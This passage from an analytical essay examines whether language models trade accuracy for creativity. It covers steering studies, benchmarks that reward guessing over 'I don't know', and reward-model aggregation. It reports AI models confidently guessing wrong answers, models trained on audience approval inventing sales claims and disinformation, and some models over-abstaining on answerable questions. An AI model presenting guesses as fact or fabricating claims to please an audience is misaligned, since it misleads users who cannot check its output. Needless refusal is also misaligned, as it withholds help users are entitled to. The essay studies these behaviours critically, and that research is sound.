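Glazer and colleagues' figures don't show a consistent trade-off, although they call it "a structural feature of how these models are built". Steering the two models toward livelier stories, from α = 0 to α = +2, lowered their accuracy by 6.2 and 11.2 percentage points and raised surprise by only 0.006 and 0.004. At α = +1.5, both models wrote less surprising stories and got more trivia wrong than they did without steering. At α = −1.5, one model lost 29% of its surprise and gained no accuracy.

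The measure of accuracy is also narrow. The models had to reply with a word or short phrase, and a reply counted only if it matched an accepted answer. Some of the published corrections therefore replace a true answer with one that matches the accepted answer. When asked in which decade of the 17th century Parliament's New Model Army came into being, an unaltered model replied "1645", which is true. The altered model replied "1640s", and the score went up. When asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, a model replied "clothing" before it was altered and "skirt" afterwards. Most of the published examples do replace a wrong answer with a right one, but a higher score can reflect both fewer falsehoods and answers that better fit the form of the question.

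Part of the creativity direction, v, may also simply mean "avoid the obvious", because the creative prompts told the model to avoid the most obvious use of the cue words and the plain prompts didn't. In trivia, the obvious answer is usually right, so adding a push away from it would produce wrong answers even if there were no deeper connection between stories and falsehoods.

The hallucination direction has a similar problem. Glazer and colleagues built it from questions the model got wrong and different questions it got right. The ones it got wrong are presumably harder or more obscure, so the direction may partly reflect unfamiliar subject matter. An unconventional story about petrol is also unfamiliar material for a model.

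As a control, Glazer and colleagues compared the creativity and hallucination directions with one for positive sentiment, built from film reviews, which should be unrelated to both. In Llama the similarities were reassuringly small, at −0.07 for creativity and −0.13 for hallucination. In Qwen they were −0.46 and −0.39. Two random directions among thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity very close to zero, so −0.46 is a large overlap. The sign depends only on which reviews are subtracted from which, so a direction for negative sentiment would have a similarity of +0.46 to creativity. The main result still holds, because the similarity between Qwen's creativity and hallucination directions is about 0.69 even after the sentiment component is removed from both. But directions built this way can share features nobody intended to measure, and the researchers checked only sentiment.

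Glazer and colleagues give trivia results only for those of the top ten components whose gains stood out from the random ones. These results support the claim that some components that help with stories hurt trivia, but they don't show whether the rest of the ten made trivia better or worse. Glazer and colleagues also don't report steering with random directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a related experiment that tested random directions and directions built from shuffled labels. Both had almost no effect on the model's traits, while the real directions had effects three to ten times as large. The same check on trivia would show how much of the 11.2-point loss came from simply disturbing the model.

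Disturbance alone can't explain the gains, though. Pushing the two models away from the creative state made them 4 and 5 points more accurate, and random damage should not improve accuracy. Something that helps these models write unconventional stories also seems to operate when they answer trivia, and to make them somewhat less accurate. Both models are small and date from 2024, and Glazer and colleagues say that larger ones may behave differently.

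### A direction for hallucination

Researchers had steered hallucination before. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that takes a written definition of a trait and finds a matching direction in the model's activations. Its main examples are evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the company also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy*, the tests included the same Qwen and Llama models that Glazer and colleagues later used. A model steered towards hallucination made up a recipe for Martian soup.

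Anthropic defined this direction by hallucination, without reference to creative writing, so it is a cleaner target than a direction extracted from unconventional stories. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtracting such a vector suppresses the trait without retraining, and researchers have also combined vectors to control several traits at once.

Combining them suggests a test of the trade-off, which is to remove the part of the creativity direction that lies along the hallucination direction and steer with what is left. The two directions have a similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, so about 67% of the vector's length would remain in Qwen and about 72% in Llama. If steering with the remainder still made stories more surprising and didn't change trivia answers, the two abilities would be separable even in these small models. If it had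 no effect on the stories, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger.

### Reducing hallucination and then measuring ideas

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* measured how three methods for reducing hallucination affected models' ideas. The researchers, most of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, expected all three methods to make the ideas less creative.

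In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, answers those questions, and then revises. At every token, DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") subtracts the scores an early layer would give each word from the last layer's scores, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. Retrieval finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

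The researchers measured divergent thinking in two ways. For each of 199 programming problems, they counted how many of the techniques in a model's solution were missing from a set of about 30 human solutions. For stories, they measured how rarely the model repeated short sequences of words. The changes below are relative to the same model without the method.

| Method | New techniques in programs | Variety of wording in stories |
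|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% (Llama 1B); +2% to +4% (Llama 8B, Qwen-coder 7B); −3% to +2% (Mistral 7B) | +5% to +8% (Llama 1B and 8B); about +2% (Mistral 7B) |
| DoLa | Mostly −0.5% to −2.5%, with one rise to about +3% (Mistral 7B) | About −8% at worst (Llama 1B); −2% to −3% (Llama 8B, Mistral 7B) |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3%, with no pattern | Not tested |

Chain of Verification mostly raised these numbers, when it should have lowered them if making a model more accurate always made it less inventive. The effects are modest, however, and the study has a serious gap. It relied on earlier work for evidence that the three methods reduce hallucination and never measured whether they did so in these tasks. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy each model gained alongside its change in inventiveness.

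Output can also score well for qualities that no customer wants. A program counts as divergent if it uses unusual techniques, even if it doesn't work, and a story made of random words would score very well for variety. The researchers separately measured the share of programs that passed every test and obeyed every constraint, and none of the methods changed it much. Retrieval had little chance to help, because the problems were puzzles told as little stories and the documents were coding tutorials.

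Chain of Verification and DoLa intervene at different points, which may be why they had opposite effects. DoLa narrows the choice of words while the model is still producing ideas. Chain of Verification has the model write a draft and then evaluate it, much as Bown described human creativity. The checking questions may also lead the model to approaches it hadn't considered. A simpler explanation is that the model does more work and gets a second attempt, but the researchers did not run the comparison that would distinguish between these explanations.

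They did follow up on DoLa, by training simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it was about to write an unusual program. Early layers predicted this better than late ones. DoLa subtracts the early layers' contribution, so it may be removing what the unusual programs depend on. When the researchers instead amplified the five layers most associated with unusual solutions and weakened the five least associated, Llama and Qwen-coder used more new techniques, and the share of correct programs did not fall.

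The layers differ between the two studies. Glazer and colleagues singled out components in layers 10 to 17, around the middle of both models, while the layers associated with unusual programs tend to come early. A classifier trained on Llama's activations also didn't work on Qwen-coder. A model may produce plot twists and programming tricks in largely different ways, in which case it has no single "creativity" to trade for accuracy.

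### Ideas that have to be both new and true

A story is no worse for being false, but the medical-device firm needs ideas that are correct. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built CREATE, a test of this kind of invention. In each of its 931 questions, a model must list as many connections as it can between two things, using only what it learned in training. One question is how the drug prednisolone relates to a substance that blocks folic acid. A possible answer is that prednisolone treats ulcerative colitis, as does methotrexate, which blocks folic acid.

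The score, "creative utility", adds up the value of the chains a model offers:

s = Σ γ^(i−1) · f(i) · d(i)

The factor f is the quality of the i-th chain. It ranges from 1 to 5 depending on the chain's least specific link, and is zero if any link is false. "Both worked on the same small film" scores higher than "both live in the same country". The factor d is the chain's distance from the most similar chain already counted, so repeating an idea in other words adds almost nothing. The factor γ represents the reader's patience, and a value below 1 makes later chains count for less.

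Wadhwa and colleagues also tried looser rules that accept chains with some false links. Every model's score fell as they raised the share of links that had to be true. This drop results from how the score is calculated, because a stricter rule only removes chains from the list, which can never increase the total. The researchers applied the rules to answers that already existed, so the models' behaviour did not change. They nonetheless describe the drop as models trading factuality for utility.

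The filter is also too harsh. It uses another model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge which links are true, and one of the researchers checked 346 of its judgments. The model caught 94% of the false links, but only 52% of the links it rejected were false. Many of its mistakes concerned obscure people and things, so it was rejecting true but little-known links, which the test is designed to find. This makes accuracy seem to require giving up more invention than it does.

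Comparing models is more informative than moving the cutoff. The table gives the average number of chains per question and the share of chains in which the judge accepted every link.

| Model | Chains offered | Entirely true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5 | 17.8 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.2 | 22.6 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 | 11.5 | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.1 | 5.8 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.1 | 5.9 | 41% |

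GPT-5.5 offered more than three times as many chains as gpt-oss-120b, and a larger share of them were true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also offered more chains than Gemini 3 Pro, with a larger share true. Across these models, more invention doesn't mean less accuracy, probably because a model that knows more can find more connections and gets more of them right. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score when false chains counted, and it tied with GPT-5.5 for the highest when they didn't.

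Results for GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.5, weakly suggest a trade-off between invention and accuracy. GPT-5.5 produced about five more true chains per question but also about seven more false ones, so a smaller share of its chains were true. A customer who checks every suggestion gets more good ones from GPT-5.5, but one who trusts a suggestion picked at random is slightly better off with GPT-5. Chain length may explain part of the difference, since each extra link is another chance to be wrong.

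Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.73 with γ at 0.9, below its predecessor Gemini 3 Pro at 10.41, even though false chains earned nothing. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute this partly to its reluctance to offer anything that might not be factual. A model that withholds every connection it isn't sure of will also withhold some true ones. This is a real trade-off, but it concerns how readily a model offers uncertain connections, and a model can offer them while labeling them as guesses.

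Models found more true connections when they made more attempts. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini a second time for connections it hadn't yet given, its score rose from 8.54 to 14.20, again with no credit for false chains. Telling it to be creative raised the score only from 8.54 to 8.56. GPT-4.1's score rose from 9.39 to 16.04 when it answered the question several times independently. A customer who can afford to generate more candidates and discard the bad ones can therefore get more invention at the same standard of accuracy.

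### One setting for everything, or one for each request

The evidence for a trade-off mostly comes from experiments that applied one setting to everything the model wrote. He and colleagues did this with temperature. Glazer and colleagues added the same vector at every token, even on trivia questions, which don't call for an unconventional story. DoLa subtracts an early layer whether the next word belongs to a date or to a joke. These experiments show that no single setting is best for every task, but not that a model can't use a different setting for each.

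Let A(α) be accuracy on factual questions and C(α) the quality of stories at setting α, both on comparable scales. With one setting for everything, the best total is the maximum of A(α) + C(α). With a separate setting for each kind of request, it is the maximum of A(α) plus the maximum of C(α). The second total is never smaller than the first, and it is larger whenever no single setting is best for both. The more that improving one lowers the other, the larger the gain from switching settings.

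Glazer and colleagues' results illustrate this. Suppose a developer steered one of their models with α = −2 for trivia and α = +2 for stories. Its accuracy would rise from 50.2% to 54.2%, and its surprise from 0.051 to 0.057. The other model's accuracy would rise from 45.0% to 50.0%, and its surprise from 0.079 to 0.083. Both models would improve on both tests without any change to their weights or to the supposedly structural trade-off inside them.

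Models already switch to some extent without such help. The vector v is the difference between a model's activations under two prompts. It would have been roughly zero if the model had worked the same way whatever the request, so the models did enter a different state when asked for an unconventional story. The gains from negative steering suggest that they don't fully leave that state when asked for a fact. Glazer and colleagues propose designs that separate the two states better, by sending requests down different routes, framing the task in the prompt, or training against the overlap.

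The shared machinery still matters to companies because training changes the weights a model uses for every request. If a company rewards accuracy and training achieves it by weakening components like the ones in layers 10 to 17, the novelist will get less inventive answers, even though the company only wanted to help the law firm. Post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers for other reasons. But these side effects come from particular methods. Chain of Verification and reweighting the layers are at least small examples of methods that avoid them.

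Switching is easiest when each request is clearly of one kind. The adhesive request needs a different setting from one sentence to the next. Steering could do that, since α can change in the middle of an answer, but something has to recognize which setting each sentence needs. Some sentences also need both abilities at once. A model that writes "the adhesive might hold a dressing on fragile skin, but I know of no trial" has to make a loose connection between stationery and wound care and, a few words later, be accurate about the limits of its knowledge.

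## Why can it pay a company to let its model guess?

If post-training has rewarded a model for answering every question, it may never write "I know of no trial", even when it is able to. Companies have commercial reasons to let that happen. The tests used to rank models have mostly given no credit for declining to answer, and a customer who gets a confident answer may never find out that it was wrong.

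### Scores that make guessing free

The research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares models to students sitting an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a student should never leave a blank. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and the score for abstaining is 0. Answering wins whenever p is above zero, and it never does worse. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being someone's birthday, which still beats a certain zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing can expect 25%. The researchers imagine a Model A that always signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates, and a Model B that differs only in guessing whenever it is unsure. Model B gets the higher score.

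They propose subtracting points for wrong answers, as some versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have done. The examiner picks a threshold t between 0 and 1 and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). Abstaining still scores 0, but now

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, or p > t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t.

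| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75/0.25 = 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. This is a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.)

OpenAI's researchers checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still lead to a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Giving models a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still has a better expected score than "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing.

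OpenAI also compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and published the results. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first. But for every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the newer model and got only two more right. If the two models knew roughly the same facts, those extra answers were right about 4% of the time.

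A penalty of one twentieth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of a full point, the newer model scores −4 and the older one −51, so both would have scored higher by declining every question. The newer model is far more cautious, but by that standard it still guesses too much.

### From the scoreboard to the model

Models start out without many of the facts people ask for, so they have many occasions to guess. OpenAI's researchers prove that a model trained only to predict text will get some arbitrary facts wrong, even if its training text contains no errors, as long as it is well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, statements it gives a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. The error rate is roughly at least the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of people's birthdays appear only once,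 the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training can remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain.

The researchers' claim that benchmarks discourage this teaching is plausible, but they don't test it by training a model under each scoring rule. Companies may simply choose whichever version of a model scores higher, which would favor the one that guesses. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a more direct route, in which a benchmark is also used for training, as with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to one problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Only the right number earns a reward. If a single guess happens to be right, training strengthens it and weakens the other answers, including an honest "I can't solve this".

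OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 are consistent with this account. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards, they matched less well. But reinforcement learning can also include ratings from people, so the charts don't show how much of the decline came from test-like scoring.

OpenAI's researchers also want each question to state its confidence threshold, in words such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident". Without a stated threshold, a model has to use one level of caution, and no level is best for everybody. Stating it could make a single model the best choice at every threshold. An advertising agency collecting rough ideas might set the threshold at 20% and a medical-device firm at 95%, without either having to accept the other's default.

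This only works if the model's behaviour follows the stated threshold. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### Tests that subtract points

Several newer tests do penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions, with the help of an automated question generator, on subjects such as law, health and software. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. The models had no access to search, and the instructions told them to answer only if they were confident. The index is

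100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The penalty for a wrong answer therefore equals the reward for a right one, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The researchers also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model that knows nearly everything can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The table shows results per 100 questions for four of the 36. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates. The last column applies a harsher penalty than the benchmark does.

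| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 39 | −10 | −108 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 36 | 5 | −57 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 16 | −6 | −50 |

The top model changes with the penalty for errors. With no penalty, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tie for first. Claude 4.1 Opus ranks first when an error loses one point, and the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku ranks first when an error loses three, despite having less than half as much knowledge. The models might have abstained more if the instructions had stated the harsher penalty. Even so, a business can't choose the "most reliable" model from a table like this without first deciding how much an error costs it.

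Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions, but the flaw shows why a test also has to measure unnecessary abstention. *Know2Guess* (2026) does so by mixing questions a model should answer with questions it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B declined 94% of the questions it should have and under 4% of those it should have answered, so a model can be cautious without refusing everything.

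*Know2Guess* also shows that models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they guess. Llama-3-8B got 41% of the answerable questions right, close to Mistral's 44%, but declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined.

Two successive Google models show a similar contrast. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 55%, but their index scores were 16 and 33. The older model must therefore have given about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions and the newer one about 22. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. The older model guessed at almost everything, and Google removed nearly half of its wrong answers while losing hardly any right ones. The added caution may have made the newer model less inventive,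 as its lower score on the CREATE test suggests.

Leading models now answer many more questions correctly, but they still differ in how readily they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, drops questions that had become too easy. In December 2026 it ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. When Fable didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so 4% of the time. Fable's settings take the top three places, the lowest with a score of 64, so Argon's accuracy can be at most about 66%.

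Whether Fable or Argon is better depends on the customer. With a penalty of three points per error, Fable would score about 43. Argon makes so few errors that it would beat that score if it got half of the questions right. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. OpenAI had anticipated such cases, because a model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

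### Have the main leaderboards changed?

OpenAI's researchers argued that special hallucination tests would achieve little while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. At least one prominent leaderboard has changed its tests. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for declining to answer, and added AA-Omniscience.

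Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a later version, 5.0.1, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. Even with these weights, a lucky guess can slightly lower the score of a model as accurate as Fable 5.2. The test now has 3,000 questions, so Fable 5.2's results amount to roughly 2,370 right, 360 wrong and 270 unanswered or only partly right. If it correctly answered one more of those 270, its higher accuracy would add about 0.0033 points to the 100-point index. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 360/630 to 360/629, because the denominator excludes right answers, and that would subtract about 0.0045 points.

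Fable could gain almost three points on the overall index by abstaining wherever it now answers wrongly. Rival models can be only a few points apart, so companies now have some reason to train their models to abstain. Other parts of the index still give a failed attempt the same zero as no attempt: HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions, and the Terminal-Bench programming tests.

Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test, separate from the index, that it built with the legal software company Harvey. Any material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. That standard suits a law firm but is a poor way to judge a brainstorming assistant.

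### Would users put up with "I don't know"?

Even if every leaderboard changed, customers might still prefer a model that always answers. Wei Xing makes this argument in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025). If ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, he writes, users who expect a confident answer to everything would probably leave quickly.

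Xing's evidence about users comes from an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City in which he takes part. When the system flags its measurements as uncertain, people engage with it less than when it shows confident readings, even if the confident readings later prove wrong. He gives no figures, and because the flags appear in bad weather and during calibration, people may have other reasons to pay less attention at those times. Unlike a chatbot, an air-quality display also can't suggest where else to look.

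The 30% figure is doubtful as well. Xing calls it a conservative estimate based on the OpenAI paper, but the paper doesn't estimate how many users' questions a model should decline. Its 20% figure comes from a hypothetical example about birthdays and applies before post-training. In the ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, a model could have declined every request for information without reaching 30%.

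Xing also reads the paper as proof that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable. OpenAI says they aren't, because a model can abstain. The paper proves that calibrated models must make errors at a certain rate before post-training.

His second argument concerns cost. To measure its uncertainty, a model may have to produce several answers and compare them, and asking the user clarifying questions adds more computation. With millions of queries a day, the bill would be large. This is true of methods that sample repeatedly, but training can also teach a model to abstain in a single answer. OpenAI's researchers argue that being well calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. After its large fall in hallucinations, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index in early 2026 at less than half the cost of its rivals, according to The Decoder. We can't tell from its price how much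 reducing hallucinations added to the cost, but the amount evidently wasn't prohibitive.

Live Science's article is more convincing about how markets differ. Xing expects businesses to pay for uncertainty estimates in medical diagnosis, financial trading and supply chains, where a false answer costs far more than the computation. In 2025, he thought consumer products still determined the industry's priorities. Businesses now bring in most of the revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if he is right about what these customers will pay for, the commercial case for guessing has weakened.

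Xing's scenario also has only one alternative to a confident answer, a bare refusal. OpenAI's researchers list other ways to express doubt, such as leaving out a dubious detail or asking a question. A model that isn't sure of Kalai's birthday could say "sometime in autumn", which is true and more helpful than "I don't know". Users might mind such answers much less than refusals, but existing tests give companies little reason to find out. AA-Omniscience, for example, puts accurate but insufficiently detailed answers in a separate category, and its index gives them zero, the same as an abstention.

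### When customers can't see the error

Xing's worry is about users who dislike abstention. Guessing can also pay simply because customers miss the errors, and the exam arithmetic needs only one change to show how much this matters. Suppose a right answer earns the company 1, a discovered error costs it L, and customers discover a share d of errors. An undiscovered error also earns 1, because the customer is satisfied. If the company earns nothing from abstention, answering pays when

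p > 1 − 1/(d × (1 + L))

If customers discover every error, the rule is the same as before, and a loss of 9 gives a threshold of 90%. The threshold drops to 50% if they discover one error in five, and to zero if they discover one in ten. At zero, the company profits from every guess that has any chance of being right, even though each discovered error costs nine times what a right answer earns.

Real businesses are more complicated than the formula. Customers who catch one invented study may distrust everything else the product has told them, and a court case can make L enormous. But the formula helps explain why the same company might train for caution in a product whose output lawyers check line by line and tolerate guesses in one that people use to settle casual arguments. It also suggests that making errors easier to spot, for example with working links to sources, would change a company's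 incentives even if customers' tastes stayed the same.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns from an audience that can't check its claims. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 real texts for training and another 1,024 for evaluation. They instructed the models to stay truthful and keep to the source.

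The model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each read both versions and chose one without seeing the product description, biography or article behind them. One training method taught the model to write more like the version most of the audience preferred. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

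These are the results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Flagged as false before training | Flagged as false after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
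| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. Some were small inventions. For example, a pitch for a protective smartwatch case included the phrase "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. A post about a bombing in Quetta put the death toll at 80, while the article had reported at least 78.

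El and Zou's summary makes the trade look more regular than these figures do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative rise, equal to about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the runs it flagged exactly 2.54% both before and after training. Nearly all of the reported rise comes from one unusually low result for the original model. There is much stronger evidence for Qwen's increase on social media, where its rate of false posts nearly tripled and the three checks agreed closely.

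The claims flagged as false can't explain most of the gains in win rate. Llama's sales pitches gained almost six percentage points, while false pitches became only 0.3 points more common. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the other five and a half points would need another explanation, perhaps livelier writing. On social media, Qwen's additional false posts could account for at most about three of its seven and a half points, and Llama won more readers while making fewer false claims. A company may therefore be able to get much of the commercial gain without the falsehoods, though training on the audience's choices alone didn't reliably achieve this.

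El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and other demographic details. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by an average of 18% relative to the original models, but election disinformation did not change on average. The side effects of competing for an audience's approval therefore depend partly on who is in the audience.

A test with people supports the commercial part of the result. Participants compared sales texts from the original Llama and the trained one and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. El and Zou suggest that real users might discourage fabrication, because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. But these participants were choosing between two descriptions, and a participant who liked the silicone watch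 case in one would not have learned from either that the silicone was made up.

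## How does one group's preference reach everyone's default?

In El and Zou's experiment, training followed whichever text most of the audience preferred. Companies do something similar on a much larger scale. In a common post-training method, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The company then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Some raters may want bold ideas and others safe facts, but the reward model gives each answer only one score, which has to combine their preferences.

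### Ratings as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this merging does. They use "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. The standard method assumes that the probability of a rater choosing answer a over answer b is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

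where u is the answer's score. If different kinds of people do the rating, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by the average share of voters who prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the possible answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Suppose raters see three answers to the adhesive request. Answer A gives five striking, invented uses, stated confidently whether or not the claims behind them are true. Answer B keeps to the sources and adds a few guesses, marked as guesses. Answer C is an abstention. A share p of the raters want ideas and rank the answers A, B, C. The rest want reliability and rank them B, C, A. Each answer's Borda score is proportional to its total share of wins.

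| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bold invention) | – | p | p | 2p |
| B (grounded, with marked guesses) | 1 − p | – | 1 | 2 − p |
| C (abstention) | 1 − p | 0 | – | 1 − p |

A overtakes B when 2p > 2 − p, or p > 2/3. Above that point, training pushes the model towards bold invention for everyone, including the raters who ranked it last.

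When p is below two thirds, B wins even if most raters prefer A. With p at 60%, A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.4. B scores well because every rater ranks it above the abstention. In this example, the usual training method favors the cautious minority more than a straight vote between A and B would.

The threshold also depends on which answers the raters see. Without the abstention, A wins if half of the raters prefer it. With two differently worded abstentions, A scores 3p and B scores 3 − p, so A needs three quarters of the raters. A company could therefore shift its model's default towards caution by showing raters more abstentions.

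Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who want ideas pretended to prefer C, the abstention, to B, the scores would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A, the bold invention, would win.

The reward model also takes the prompt as input, however, so people's wishes are hidden from it only when they don't show in the prompt. It can learn to favor invention in a fairy tale and accuracy in a drug dose. Since Microsoft's Copilot data suggested that demand varies more by task than by profession, this should settle many of the conflicts, but not all. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to judge each example in a set of answers to open-ended requests, and the judges often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well on the answers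 that divided people.

### Votes don't measure stakes

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much is at stake. Suppose a dull answer costs each person who wants ideas 1 unit, and a false one costs each person who wants reliability 10. Making A the default instead of B then saves p × 1 and costs (1 − p) × 10, so A is the better choice only if

p > 10(1 − p), or p > 10/11

Bold invention does more good than harm only when p is above about 91%. Between 67% and 91%, the ratings still select it, even though it does more harm than good. At 80%, for example, it prevents 0.8 units of harm per person and causes 2. The Borda threshold of two thirds would be right only if a false answer did exactly twice as much harm as a dull one.

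Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Training on users' ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. The researchers prove that no method that sees only which answer people chose can always recover the average benefit, however many comparisons it gets. Ratings rank answers correctly if people disagree to the same extent, and in the same pattern, about every answer. That is unlikely when the choice is between an invented answer and a grounded one, because the invented answer divides people much more.

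They also tested real ratings with two conflicting aims. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on pairs of answers to prompts written to trick a language model into doing harm. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The conflict was over safety, but ratings for boldness and reliability could combine in the same way.

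They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The company can then rank answers by a score near the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that some raters strongly dislike. With one version of this method, the share of harmful answers preferred fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. For the adhesive request, this method would probably favour B. But it gives a small group something close to a veto, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An advertising agency might reasonably complain that the medical-device firm's fears had determined the agency's default.

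### The goblins

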